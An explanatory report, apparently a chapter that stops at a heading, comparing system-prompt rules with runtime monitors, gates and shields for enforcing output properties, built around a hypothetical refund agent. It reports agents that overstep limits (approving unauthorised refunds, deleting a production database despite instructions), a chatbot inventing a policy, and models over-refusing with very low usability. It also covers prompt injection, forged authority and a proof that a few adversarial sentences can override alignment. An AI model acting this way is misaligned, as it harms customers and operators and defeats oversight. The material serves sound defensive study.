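# Prompting versus Runtime Shielding as Ways to Guarantee Model Output Properties

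## What it means to guarantee a property of a model's output

Prompting and runtime shielding are two ways to get a language model's output to meet a condition a developer sets. The condition may concern format, such as a reply that another program can read, or conduct, such as a payment that stays under a limit. With prompting, the developer writes the condition into the model's input and relies on the model to comply. With runtime shielding, the developer adds a mechanism outside the model that restricts or checks the output while the model runs, making violations impossible or at least rare. (More strictly, a "shield" is one particular mechanism of this kind.) Developers can promise very different things with the two approaches, and the difference starts with how a model generates text.

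### From prompt to text to action

A language model works with tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, one run of the network, known as a forward pass, yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Software around the network picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again on the longer sequence. This continues until the pick falls on a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length cap. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, write the probability that a model answers a prompt **p** with the token sequence t₁ … tₙ as a product:

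μ(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁ | **p**) × P(t₂ | **p**, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | **p**, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The same prompt can lead to different responses on different runs. Standard networks also give every token a probability above zero. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, every possible text, including forbidden ones, has some chance of appearing.

A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's messages, usually to set out the model's role and rules. Developers train their models to give this text priority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, includes a "chain of command" for reconciling instructions from different parties. In the formula above, however, the system prompt is just the beginning of **p**. An instruction never to refund more than $500 changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow, perhaps greatly, but it does not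 remove any token from the vocabulary.

Text turns into action through tool calls. The developer lists the available operations, and the model's output can include a structured request for one of them. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own". Other code runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a request on Anthropic's platform contains an identifier, the tool's name and an input that conforms to the tool's schema (a formal description of the input's fields and what they may contain). The software surrounding the model is called the harness, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness. This arrangement is useful to a developer who wants to enforce something, because ordinary code holds the request before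 anything has happened.

### A refund agent and its four rules

Consider an online shop that lets an agent read complaints, look up orders and internal files, issue refunds and reply to customers. The shop sets four rules:

1. The reply is valid JSON, a text format that other programs can parse.
2. No refund exceeds $500.
3. The agent sends nothing outside the company after it has read a confidential file.
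4. No reply misleads the customer.

The agent is invented, but real ones have failed in similar ways. Digital Today relays an IBM vice president's account of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. Fortune reports that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist.

Each rule specifies an output property, which is a condition that an output, or a sequence of outputs and actions, either meets or doesn't. A property is syntactic if a program can decide it from the characters or fields of the output alone, and semantic if it depends on what the output means, causes or reveals. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a ban on ethnic slurs from a given list as an example of a syntactic constraint on a chatbot, and a ban on instructions for illegal activities as an example of a semantic one.

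The JSON rule is syntactic, since a parser can check it. So is the refund limit, because the amount is a field in the tool call, although somebody still has to specify the currency and decide whether two refunds of $300 on one order are allowed. The confidentiality rule concerns the order of events, so no single message reveals a violation. A program can check it from the record of the agent's actions if the files are reliably labeled and the shop has listed every channel that leads outside, including the reply to the customer, which a mechanism that watches only e-mail and web requests would miss. The rule against misleading replies is semantic, because the same sentence, such as "Your money will arrive within five days", may be true for one customer and false for the next.

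A semantic property can be turned into a syntactic one by choosing a test for it. Wadhwa and colleagues call such a test an oracle, a deterministic function that takes a finished response and returns yes or no. Their oracle for toxicity applies a cut-off of 0.5 to a classifier's score. Any proof based on this oracle is about the score, and it applies to toxicity only to the extent that the classifier is right.

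Between the prompt and the customer there are four places where a mechanism can act:

| Place | Mechanism | Use in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| In the context | A prompt rule, which the model itself must follow | Can express all four rules |
| At token choice | Constrained decoding, which removes tokens that would break a formal grammar or schema | Valid JSON |
| Before a tool call takes effect | A gate, which is a deterministic check on one proposed call, or a shield, which uses a model of the environment to block actions that would make a later violation unavoidable | The refund limit, and the confidentiality rule if the mechanism tracks which files the agent has read |
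| Before the text reaches the customer | A learned monitor, meaning a trained classifier or a second language model that judges the text | Misleading replies |

Where a limit is placed determines the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly and stay out of an attacker's reach for the guarantee to hold. If a gate enforces the refund limit, the trusted base contains the gate's code, the payment service, and the absence of any other route to that service. The model is not part of it, because the gate refuses a $5,000 refund even if the model is confused or manipulated into requesting one. If the limit is only in the prompt, the trusted base contains the model and all text that enters its context, including messages from customers who want larger refunds.

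Inputs from earlier steps also belong on the list. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) defines verification as showing that an output meets a specification given the pipeline's inputs, some of which come from machine learning. It treats this conditional claim as the only honest way to describe a system that processes natural language. In the shop's case, if a language model labels the files and marks a confidential one as public, the gate can work as designed and still let that file out.

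Enforcement can also stop an output or action that is permitted, which is called a false block. An agent that refuses every refund never breaks the $500 limit, so a low violation rate is of little use without a measure of how much legitimate work the agent still completes. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) tested seven models with a safety policy in the prompt and no other enforcement, and the safety score rose for all of them. GPT-4o reached 83.3% on safety but only 4.2% on usability, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.8% and 8.3%. GPT-5.4-mini was about as safe, at 77.5%, but scored 79.2% on usability. All of these models have since been superseded, and the spread between them is probably more informative than any one figure.

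### Four grades of assurance

In this report, a guarantee is a statement that, under listed assumptions, a property holds for every input in a stated class or fails with at most a stated probability. Two grades of assurance meet this definition, and two weaker grades are often mistaken for guarantees.

**An exact guarantee** covers every input in the stated class. For example, a gate that rejects any refund whose amount field exceeds 500 guarantees the refund limit exactly. If the trusted base works correctly, the limit holds regardless of how the model works or what the customer wrote.

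**A proved bound** allows violations but puts a proven limit on their probability. The verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues built computes such bounds by growing a tree of possible responses to one prompt. At each step it selects the most probable unresolved sequence. If the sequence is unfinished, the verifier runs one forward pass to get the probabilities of all its continuations. If it is complete, the verifier applies the oracle. The total probability of the responses that have passed is a lower bound on the chance of compliance, and one minus the total for those that have failed is an upper bound. If passing responses account for 90% of the probability and failing ones for 4%, the true figure lies between 90% and 96%, with no sampling error.

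Repeated sampling gives much looser bounds on the same budget. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, the verifier placed the average chance of a compliant response between 3% and 32%, while a sampling-based verifier could only place it between 2% and 95%. A proved bound can therefore show that a model usually fails to comply. The proofs apply only to fixed weights, particular prompts and the model's raw probabilities, and the responses in these experiments were at most 16 or 32 tokens long. The computation needed grows with length, so the method is far from able to cover everything a refund agent writes in a working day.

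**An estimated rate** comes from trying the system on a sample. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) measured how often coding agents obey written project rules. Claude Code running claude-opus-5 complied 78.0% of the time with direct instructions and 77.2% when the instruction came with a reason, but only 64.2% when the rule was conditional. The rate therefore depends on the wording tested as well as the model. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that developers must estimate such probabilities again from new runs after a model update. Even if 1,000 independent trials produce no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

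**A request** is a rule written into the prompt without any measurement of how often the model follows it. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) describes compliance with such a rule as "a probabilistic outcome". Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls the practice "Pretty Please" enforcement and cites a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to make any changes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 5 of 14 policy layers in production relied on the model's own compliance, while no academic proposal in its survey did.

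A model's own report that it has followed the rules does not strengthen the guarantee. *Grading the Graders* (2026), which ranks verification schemes by who sets the condition and what they guarantee, puts such self-reports at the lowest level. It puts a second language model's answer there too, because the two models' errors are likely to be related. That seems too harsh where someone has measured the second model's error rate against independent evidence, since this provides an estimated error rate, though not a proof.

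### Why a high compliance rate is not a guarantee

Suppose that tests show the refund agent obeying the $500 rule in 99.9% of steps, with nothing but the prompt to enforce it. The violation rate per step is p = 0.001. If steps are independent, the chance that one step is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n steps in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. So

P(at least one violation in n steps) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

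This gives a risk of about 9.5% over 100 steps, about 63% over 1,000, and more than 99% over 5,000. To keep the risk over 1,000 steps to 1%, the shop would need a violation rate of about one in 100,000 per step. To establish that rate at 95% confidence by testing alone, it would need some 300,000 trials without a failure.

Real inputs also differ in how likely they are to produce the unwanted behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a version of the formula that gives each query i its own probability pᵢ, so that the total risk is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). They note that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, and that much of the risk comes from the few worst queries, which a small test will probably miss. They therefore extrapolate from the worst queries found in testing. When they used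 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but they assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

Independence is also an assumption, and it is often false for agents because each step builds on the text of earlier ones. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the independent product as only a baseline and replace the constant p with a hazard, the chance of a first failure at step t given none before it. They also collect evidence that one error makes the next more likely. For example, one older coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

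Dependence between steps can also make an agent more reliable than independence would predict. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested models on chains of up to 20 linked subtasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. If subtasks were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap is an artefact, because the chains did not re-grade every intermediate step. The rest is plausibly because a model that copes with the early part of a task tends to cope with the later part. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found a positive correlation between step errors in only one of four conditions, and it was small, so developers do not seem to have a general correction they could apply.

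The 63% figure assumes that violations are independent across steps. Without that assumption, an average violation rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps could mean a chance of at least one violation as low as 0.1%, if one run in 1,000 violates the property at every step and the rest never do, or as high as 100%, if every run contains exactly one violation. Whatever the dependence between steps, the chance is at most n × p, where n is the number of steps and p is the average violation rate per step. A proved rate of one in 100,000 per step would therefore cap the risk over 1,000 steps at 1%.

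The independence assumption is sound when someone sends the same prompt to a model repeatedly, each time in a fresh conversation. Each response is then an independent draw from the same distribution, so a rare failure becomes likely with enough attempts. If a customer finds a message that makes the agent request an excessive refund 5% of the time, sixty attempts have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. All sixty fail if a gate checks the amount and the trusted base works correctly.

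## Which properties a runtime mechanism can enforce

A gate can enforce the refund limit because it only has to check the amount in one proposed call. Other conditions depend on earlier events, later events, or what the agent would have done for a different customer, and no mechanism has all of this information when it has to act. Computer scientists worked out most of these limits long before language models were in use, while studying how to run programs they did not trust. Their results also apply to agents because they don't depend on how the monitored program chooses its steps.

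### Monitors that watch and halt

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that observe a program's steps and terminate the program when its next step would violate a policy. Firewalls and many operating system security checks work this way. The monitor has information only about the steps so far and the step about to happen. It has none about later steps or what the program would do on other inputs, and it does not analyse the program itself. In an agent, the steps are tool calls and messages.

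Call a sequence of steps an execution. Write σ for any execution, finite or infinite, τ for a finite one, τσ for τ followed by σ, and σ[..i] for the first i steps of σ. A policy P accepts or rejects Π, the set of all executions a system can produce. Schneider derives three conditions that P must meet if a monitor of this kind is to enforce it:

1. There is a test p on single executions such that P(Π) holds if and only if p(σ) holds for every σ in Π. The monitor sees only one execution, so it has nothing else to base a decision on.
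2. If ¬p(τ), then ¬p(τσ) for every σ. The program might stop right after τ, so the monitor has to reject τ, and with it any continuation that would have put things right.
3. If ¬p(σ), then ¬p(σ[..i]) for some i. A rejection has to come after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which means that any sequence that violates one does so by some finite step, and no later action can undo the violation. The refund limit is a safety property because once the agent issues a $600 refund, nothing it does later can make the sequence compliant. A monitor that watches one execution and can only halt it cannot enforce any other kind of property.

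That is an upper limit, and monitors cannot enforce some safety properties either. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) identified the exact boundary for monitors that are both sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through obeys the property, and transparent if it leaves executions that already obey the property unchanged, which rules out false blocks. They proved that a halting monitor can meet both conditions for exactly those safety properties that the empty sequence satisfies and that a program can decide on every finite sequence. The empty sequence must satisfy the property because it is all that remains when a monitor rejects the first step.

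### The confidentiality rule, step by step

A safety property can be written as a security automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. If the rules allow no move for the program's next step, the monitor stops the program. Schneider's first example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, which is almost the same as the shop's third rule.

The automaton has two states. It starts in "no file read", where every step is acceptable and a FileRead moves it to "file read". There it accepts every step except a Send, and no step leads back. For the shop, FileRead means opening a confidential file and Send means anything that leaves the company. One conversation might run like this:

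| Proposed step | Kind of step | State before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's complaint | Neither | No file read | Allow, same state |
| E-mail the delivery company about the parcel | Send | No file read | Allow, same state |
| Open the confidential fraud file | FileRead | No file read | Allow, move to "file read" |
| Look up the order | Neither | File read | Allow, same state |
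| Reply to the customer | Send | File read | Stop |

The e-mail and the reply are both Sends, so a check without memory would have to treat them alike. The automaton distinguishes them with one bit of memory. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of that kind of memory in a calendar task where no single disclosure exceeds the user's consent but several together can. An agent running the model Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, 20 of 60 runs still exceeded the limit. With a guard that added up the disclosures, none did, and that guard blocked none of the 60 harmless control runs.

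In practice, a developer would rather refuse a step and let the agent try something else than terminate the whole agent. According to Schneider, giving monitors this option does not enlarge the class of policies they can enforce. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) reaches a matching result for tool-using agents. A gate that decides before each irreversible call can enforce exactly the safety policies for which its memory is enough to tell whether the actions so far are acceptable, provided it gets correct answers to the yes-or-no questions it depends on, such as whether a file is confidential. For example, it can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient by keeping one running total per recipient and day.

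The shop's list of outside channels has to be complete here too, and Schneider warns that some ways of sending may be "buried deep" in a program. A refund with a free-text note counts as a Send. Arguably any refund does if the decision depended on the fraud file, because the customer sees the outcome. The automaton's state also has to be stored where the agent cannot overwrite it, and it has to last as long as the information does. If the agent saves notes and rereads them in later conversations, an automaton that resets with each conversation will let it send out information it read in an earlier one.

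### Answering eventually and answering in time

Suppose the shop also wants every complaint to get an answer eventually. An answer may still come however long a customer has waited, so no finite record of the agent's steps contains a violation. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define a liveness property as one that every finite sequence can be continued to satisfy. Halting the agent would not help, because it could then no longer answer complaints. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's payment, and an automaton can forbid every step except delivery, but the seller can still do nothing.

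Many practical requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P of single executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof pairs the smallest safety property S that contains P with the liveness property "the execution is in P or outside S". For example, if the requirement is "the agent answers every complaint, but never before looking up the order", a monitor can enforce the safety part by blocking answers before the lookup, but it cannot enforce the liveness part, that every complaint eventually gets an answer.

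A deadline turns the promise into a safety property. If the shop requires an answer within 24 hours, a violation is visible once the 24 hours are up, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A halting monitor still cannot enforce the deadline, because time keeps passing after it stops the agent. Schneider points out that a limit counted in execution steps would be enforceable. If the rule is "an answer within 50 steps", the monitor can halt the agent before step 51, which complies with the rule as written but leaves the customer without an answer.

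*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds this difference into the theory by dividing events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. The paper compares two policies. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the clock ticks, but it can observe both and refuse logins until enough ticks have passed, so the policy is enforceable. The second policy requires a delivery within three time units of a request. If three ticks follow a request without a delivery, the sequence is still compliant, but a fourth tick violates the policy and no monitor can prevent that tick. A monitor could refuse all requests, but it would then block the many that would have led to a punctual delivery.

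Basin and colleagues proved that a monitor can enforce a policy if and only if three conditions hold: every violation becomes irreparable at a step the monitor could have prevented, a program can decide whether any given finite sequence of steps is the beginning of a compliant execution, and the empty sequence complies. A program can check these conditions for policies written as finite-state automata, although the check can take a lot of computation (the problem is PSPACE-complete). No program can check them for every policy written as an automaton with a stack.

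In the shop, the mechanism can observe customers' messages, fraud alerts from the bank and the passage of time, but it can prevent only refunds and replies. It can therefore enforce "no refund within an hour of a fraud alert" but not "no fraud alert within an hour of a refund". Which events a mechanism can prevent depends on where it sits, since a program that reads yesterday's e-mail log cannot stop e-mails that have already been sent. Control can also come in degrees, and *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) arranges actions in a lattice according to how much control the mechanism has over them. When an event that the mechanism cannot prevent would complete a violation, the mechanism can only try to refuse an earlier step that made the violation possible. Shields compute which steps to refuse by solving a safety game.

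### Properties that compare executions

The shop might want customers with the same order and the same complaint to get the same refund, whatever their names suggest about their origin. If one such customer gets $40 and another gets $100, either refund could be right on its own, and only comparing them reveals a problem. This requirement fails Schneider's first condition because no test on single executions captures it.

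Clarkson and Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties in their 2009 paper *Hyperproperties*. A property of single executions corresponds to a set of executions, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so a system satisfies or violates it as a whole. One example is an average response time of under one second across all executions. Another is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. Equal treatment has the same structure as noninterference, with the customer's name as the input that must have no effect.

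A monitor's intervention can itself violate a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If all executions are removed except those that output the secret bit, the system leaks it every time. Halting monitors work by removing executions, which never violates a safety property but can violate a policy on information flow.

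Pandey and colleagues apply the theory to agents that disclose information. In their main example, an assistant may tell colleagues when a person is free but must not let the reason for a busy slot influence what it offers. The assistant offers slot 10 in one execution, where the busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 in another, where it is a confidential job interview. They prove that a monitor that sees one execution at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this kind. A system that could produce only one execution would comply, because there would be no other execution to conflict with it, so flagging that execution would be a false alarm.

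They also showed the example to nine language models acting as judges, using ten variants with three repetitions each. When judging one action at a time, eight models blocked nothing in 30 trials each. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in 3 of 30, against 1 of 30 for a harmless control. When the same models saw both executions side by side, eight flagged all 30 pairs and Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17. The scenarios are synthetic, and the theorem already guaranteed that judges seeing a single execution could not succeed without false alarms. The side-by-side results are more informative because they suggest that current models can usually recognise the problem when they see both executions.

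A developer who cares about such a property can accept false alarms, audit the system offline, or build a monitor that compares executions. The shop could replay complaints with only the name changed and compare the refunds. Because replies vary from run to run, one mismatched pair proves little, so the audit estimates how often the refunds differ. The shop also has to decide which differences count. Pandey and colleagues first found a stable, statistically significant leak in an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then discovered that the model had offered the same slots in both conditions and that their software was counting a word that happened to be phrased differently.

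Comparing executions does not always show whether a property holds, either. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) discusses policies on which no monitor can reach a verdict after any finite amount of observation. One such policy requires every execution to look, to an outsider, like some execution that began in a public state. A monitor that has not yet seen a match cannot report a violation, because a match may still appear later.

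The usual solution is to enforce a stricter safety property that implies the desired one. The shop's third rule does this. The shop presumably wants nothing in a confidential file to influence what outsiders learn, which is a hyperproperty. "Send nothing after reading" is a property of single executions that a two-state automaton can enforce, and it achieves the shop's aim if the definition of Send is complete. The drawback is that it can also block harmless messages. In the last row of the table above, the monitor stops a reply that may have said only that the parcel will arrive on Tuesday. Schneider notes that the strictest substitute, which forbids every execution, enforces every safety policy. Pandey and colleagues mention an alternative that changes the agent's input instead of checking its output. If the system generates each message from the permitted information alone, the forbidden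 influence cannot arise, but the agent loses any help the confidential file would have given it.

### Holding actions back

The monitors discussed so far can only accept an action or refuse it. Ligatti and colleagues studied a more powerful kind, the edit automaton, which can also suppress an action and insert it later. At each move it either outputs an action without taking anything from the program's queue, or takes the next action from the queue without outputting it. It can therefore simulate a series of actions, store them, and release them all once the series turns out to be acceptable, much as databases handle transactions.

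Suppose the shop requires that a ledger entry eventually follows every refund. This isn't a safety property, because a refund that has no entry yet might get one at the next step. An edit automaton enforces the rule by holding each refund until the agent writes the entry, then releasing both. It doesn't make the agent write the entry, but it prevents any refund from going out without one.

The properties that edit automata can enforce by this method are the infinite renewal properties. For an infinite execution σ, such a property satisfies

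p(σ) ⇔ σ has infinitely many finite beginnings τ with p(τ)

Each acceptable beginning is an occasion to empty the store. If there are infinitely many, every action gets out sooner or later. If there are only finitely many, the output ends at the last acceptable one. As before, the empty sequence has to be acceptable and a program has to be able to decide p on finite sequences. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as "the program eventually performs an audit". (The exact limit for edit automata is slightly wider, because of a corner case in which the automaton can compute the only acceptable continuation by itself.)

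"Every complaint eventually gets an answer" is generally not a renewal property. In a busy shop, a new complaint arrives before the agent has answered the last one, so there may never be a moment when all complaints have been answered, even if each one eventually is. An edit automaton waiting for such a moment would release nothing. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point about programs that open and close several resources with overlapping use.

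*Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* finds a gap between the edit automata that people can write and those that the theorems construct. When a sequence is bad, the constructed automata output only its longest acceptable beginning, whereas a shop would probably want to drop one faulty refund and carry on with the next customer.

Storing an action also works only if nobody needs its result in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of e-mail, where a monitor cannot pretend to send a message and then wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it. Agents face this restriction constantly because they choose each step after reading the result of the last one. In theory, monitors that must return a result for every action can still enforce more than the safety properties, including some liveness properties, as Reddy (2009) found in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results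 Model*. But a gate that must allow or refuse a payment immediately loses this advantage. Ray proves that no such gate can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" without blocking compliant executions. The gate cannot retract a payment it has allowed, and refusing one also blocks an agent that would have confirmed it in the next step.

### Complete replies, streamed replies and tool calls

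The length cap makes every reply from a language model finite, so replies are much easier to control than a program that runs forever. Ligatti and colleagues observe that if all executions are finite, every property is a renewal property. A harness can therefore enforce any property that a program can decide from the whole text, by holding each reply until it is complete, checking it, and then releasing or withholding it. This includes properties that only the last word settles, such as containing the order number exactly once, or staying under 200 words and ending with the return deadline. The harness only needs an acceptable fallback, such as silence or a fixed message that passes the check. Holding replies back doesn't enforce a rule against misleading replies, because that rule depends on what the reply means.

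Many products stream text to the user as the model generates it, which avoids a wait but gives up most of this power. The harness can stop the stream but cannot take back what the user has already read, so it becomes a halting monitor, which can enforce only safety properties. It can no longer enforce even "the reply is valid JSON", because an unfinished JSON text is invalid until its last bracket arrives. The nearest safety property is that the text so far can still be completed to valid JSON, and constrained decoding maintains this at every token.

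Enforcing a safety property on streamed text can also give less protection than it seems to. A monitor that forbids sixteen-digit card numbers can block the sixteenth digit, but by then the customer has seen the other fifteen. To prevent this, the system can buffer enough text to hold the whole number until the monitor recognises it. The monitor is then in effect a small edit automaton. A longer buffer lets it check more text before release but adds delay, so the developer has to choose the length.

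For harmful content, which has no fixed length, researchers have turned to prediction. The streaming monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) performs about as well as detectors that read the full text, after seeing on average the first 18% of the tokens. *StreamGuard*, from *Predict, Don't React* (2026), estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a partial reply are, and it intervened in time more often than a comparable monitor trained to find the point where harm begins. Both results are estimated rates, not guarantees. A partial reply that could still continue harmlessly is not yet a violation, so a monitor that stops it will sometimes block a harmless reply, and one that waits will sometimes intervene too late.

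Tool calls differ in whether they can be delayed. A database lookup has to run immediately because the agent needs the answer, but it usually changes nothing. An e-mail cannot be recalled once it is sent. Whether a refund can be delayed depends on how the shop builds its system. If the refund tool pays out at once, only a check before the call can stop an improper refund. If the tool instead queues refunds for the shop to settle each night, a monitor can review the day's refunds together before they are paid and enforce conditions that no check on a single call could. A developer can therefore make more properties enforceable by redesigning the tools, without changing the model or the monitor.

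### Several monitors at once

The shop can use separate mechanisms for different rules. Schneider shows that halting monitors used together enforce the conjunction of their policies, so an execution gets through if and only if every monitor accepts it. One component can guard the payment service and another the outgoing mail, each with a small policy that a person can read. Enforcing the payment policy then requires trusting only the component that handles payments. False blocks also accumulate, because a permitted action has to pass every monitor. Combining monitors that each examine a single execution does not make it possible to compare executions, no matter how many are used.

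The conjunction result holds because halting a program never breaks a safety property. Monitors that insert or rewrite text can break one. If one component checks that a reply is valid JSON and a later one appends a legal notice, the customer's software receives a reply it cannot parse, even though both components worked as designed. The format check therefore has to come last.

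## Rules written in the prompt

The shop could put all four rules in the system prompt, in plain English, instead of using monitors. This takes minutes and needs no code, but compliance then depends entirely on the model.

A rule in the prompt changes how likely each output is but doesn't make any output impossible. Suppose a customer demands $900 back and the agent has started to write a call to the refund tool. Without a rule, "900" may well be the most likely amount. If the prompt includes "Never refund more than $500", a smaller amount becomes much more likely, as does a different kind of output, such as a message that passes the case to a human, but "900" remains possible.

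The harness also puts the rule, as part of the system prompt, in the same token sequence as the customer's messages and the results of tool calls. Special tokens mark where each part begins, but only training determines how much weight the model gives to the text that follows each marker. A program can send a database a command and a user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command, but language models have no equivalent. A line in a complaint such as "the manager has already approved this refund in full" therefore affects the same probabilities as the shop's rule. Security researchers call it prompt injection when outsiders use such text to make a model follow their instructions.

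### Ranking instructions by source

Model developers try to reduce this problem by training their models to follow an instruction hierarchy. Instructions in the system prompt take priority over those from the user, and both take priority over anything in a web page, file or other tool result. Training typically presents the model with conflicts between these levels and rewards responses that follow the higher one. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) lists several variants, including reinforcement learning on such conflicts and a method that attaches a signal to each token to show which part of the context it came from.

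A text's rank isn't always obvious from where it appears. If the system prompt tells the agent to obey a permission checker, the checker's verdict has the system's authority, even though it arrives as a tool result. As McCauley and colleagues point out, a document that merely claims to contain such a verdict has no authority. The model has to tell the two apart, and attackers can forge this kind of authority, for example in notes an agent saves for later.

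Hierarchy training can make violations much rarer by adjusting the model's weights so that the model is more likely to obey the higher level in situations resembling the training examples. It doesn't add a component that blocks forbidden output, so the model stays in the trusted base. Developers have to measure how well the training worked, and the rate they estimate, even if excellent, applies only to the conflicts in the test.

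### How a prompt can outweigh a rule

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) worked out mathematically how far text in the context could override a model's training. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, assumes a function that scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. They analysed the average score of the next sentence the model writes after a given prompt.

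The framework treats the model's probability distribution P as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is ill-behaved, P₊ is well-behaved, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. In a well-trained model α is tiny. But a prompt changes the weights, in the way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. If w is the weight of the ill-behaved component after prompt s, then

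w / (1 − w) = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Text that P₋ would be much more likely to produce than P₊ therefore raises w. Suppose α is 0.001, and an attacker writes sentences that are each ten times as likely under P₋ as under P₊:

| Sentences from the attacker | Odds (ill-behaved to well-behaved) | Weight of the ill-behaved component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10 to 999 | 1.0% |
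| 2 | 100 to 999 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 999 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 999 | 90.9% |
| 5 | 100,000 to 999 | 99.0% |

If better training lowered α to one in a million, the attacker would need only three more sentences to reach the same weights.

The main theorem generalises this example. It needs two assumptions about the components. The first is that they stay distinguishable: however much text P₋ has already produced, its next sentence still favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, where β is measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The second is that P₋ stays bad, with an average score of at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero there is a prompt of

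(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. In the example β is ln 10, or about 2.3. With ε = 0.1 the formula gives 4.6, so five sentences are enough.

A system prompt counts as evidence for P₊. If the shop's prompt contains two sentences that are each ten times as likely under P₊, the odds start at 1 to 99,900, and the attacker needs two more sentences than before. Wolf and colleagues prove, with some further assumptions, that the prompt length that suffices for an attack grows roughly in proportion to the length of the system prompt. A prompt rule thus lengthens the attack needed by a finite amount. The model's own refusals also become part of the context and count as evidence for P₊, so an attack spread over a conversation needs more text in total. Sampling n replies and keeping the best one adds ln(n)/β sentences to the bound,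 or two sentences in the example for n = 100.

### How well the assumptions fit real models

The paper's abstract states the result for any behaviour that a model has some chance of showing, within the limits of its framework. The framework treats the model's distribution as a mixture of a better and a worse part, which assumes almost nothing because any distribution can be split this way. But the result also depends on the strong assumption that the worse part persists. If a model breaks a rule in one reply out of 1,000, purely at random and regardless of the context, its bad replies have non-zero probability, but no prompt makes them more likely, because the model has no lasting ill-behaved component for a prompt to bring out.

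The theorem also can't show that a particular model is vulnerable, because a model that behaved well after every prompt would have no component that meets the assumptions. Whether training can produce such a model remains an empirical question.

Wolf and colleagues tested their predictions on Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model that Meta had trained with human feedback. Nobody can extract the true components from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the unwanted behaviour and used it in place of P₋. They then prompted the original with sentences generated by the copy. For a behaviour labelled "agreeableness", the original's output moved towards the copy's as the prompt grew and switched after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from the model's probabilities. A default system prompt delayed the switch by about one sentence. Across their experiments, they put ln(1/α)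 between 18 and 30, so even an initial weight α between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion evidently gave little protection.

The fitted β was also about five times larger for the safety-trained model than for the version without that training. Safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. The researchers leave this as a conjecture, which seems right because they tested only one model family and used a stand-in for P₋.

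These results have limits for a shop using a current model. The theorem proves that a suitable prompt exists, but an attacker has to find it, ideally with access to something like P₋. Context windows are finite, although a few sentences fit into any of them. The framework covers only the next sentence, whereas a harmful action may take several steps. The experiments show that the mechanism worked in one older model, but not how easily it works in newer models with hierarchy training, for which the available evidence comes from benchmarks.

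### How often models obey

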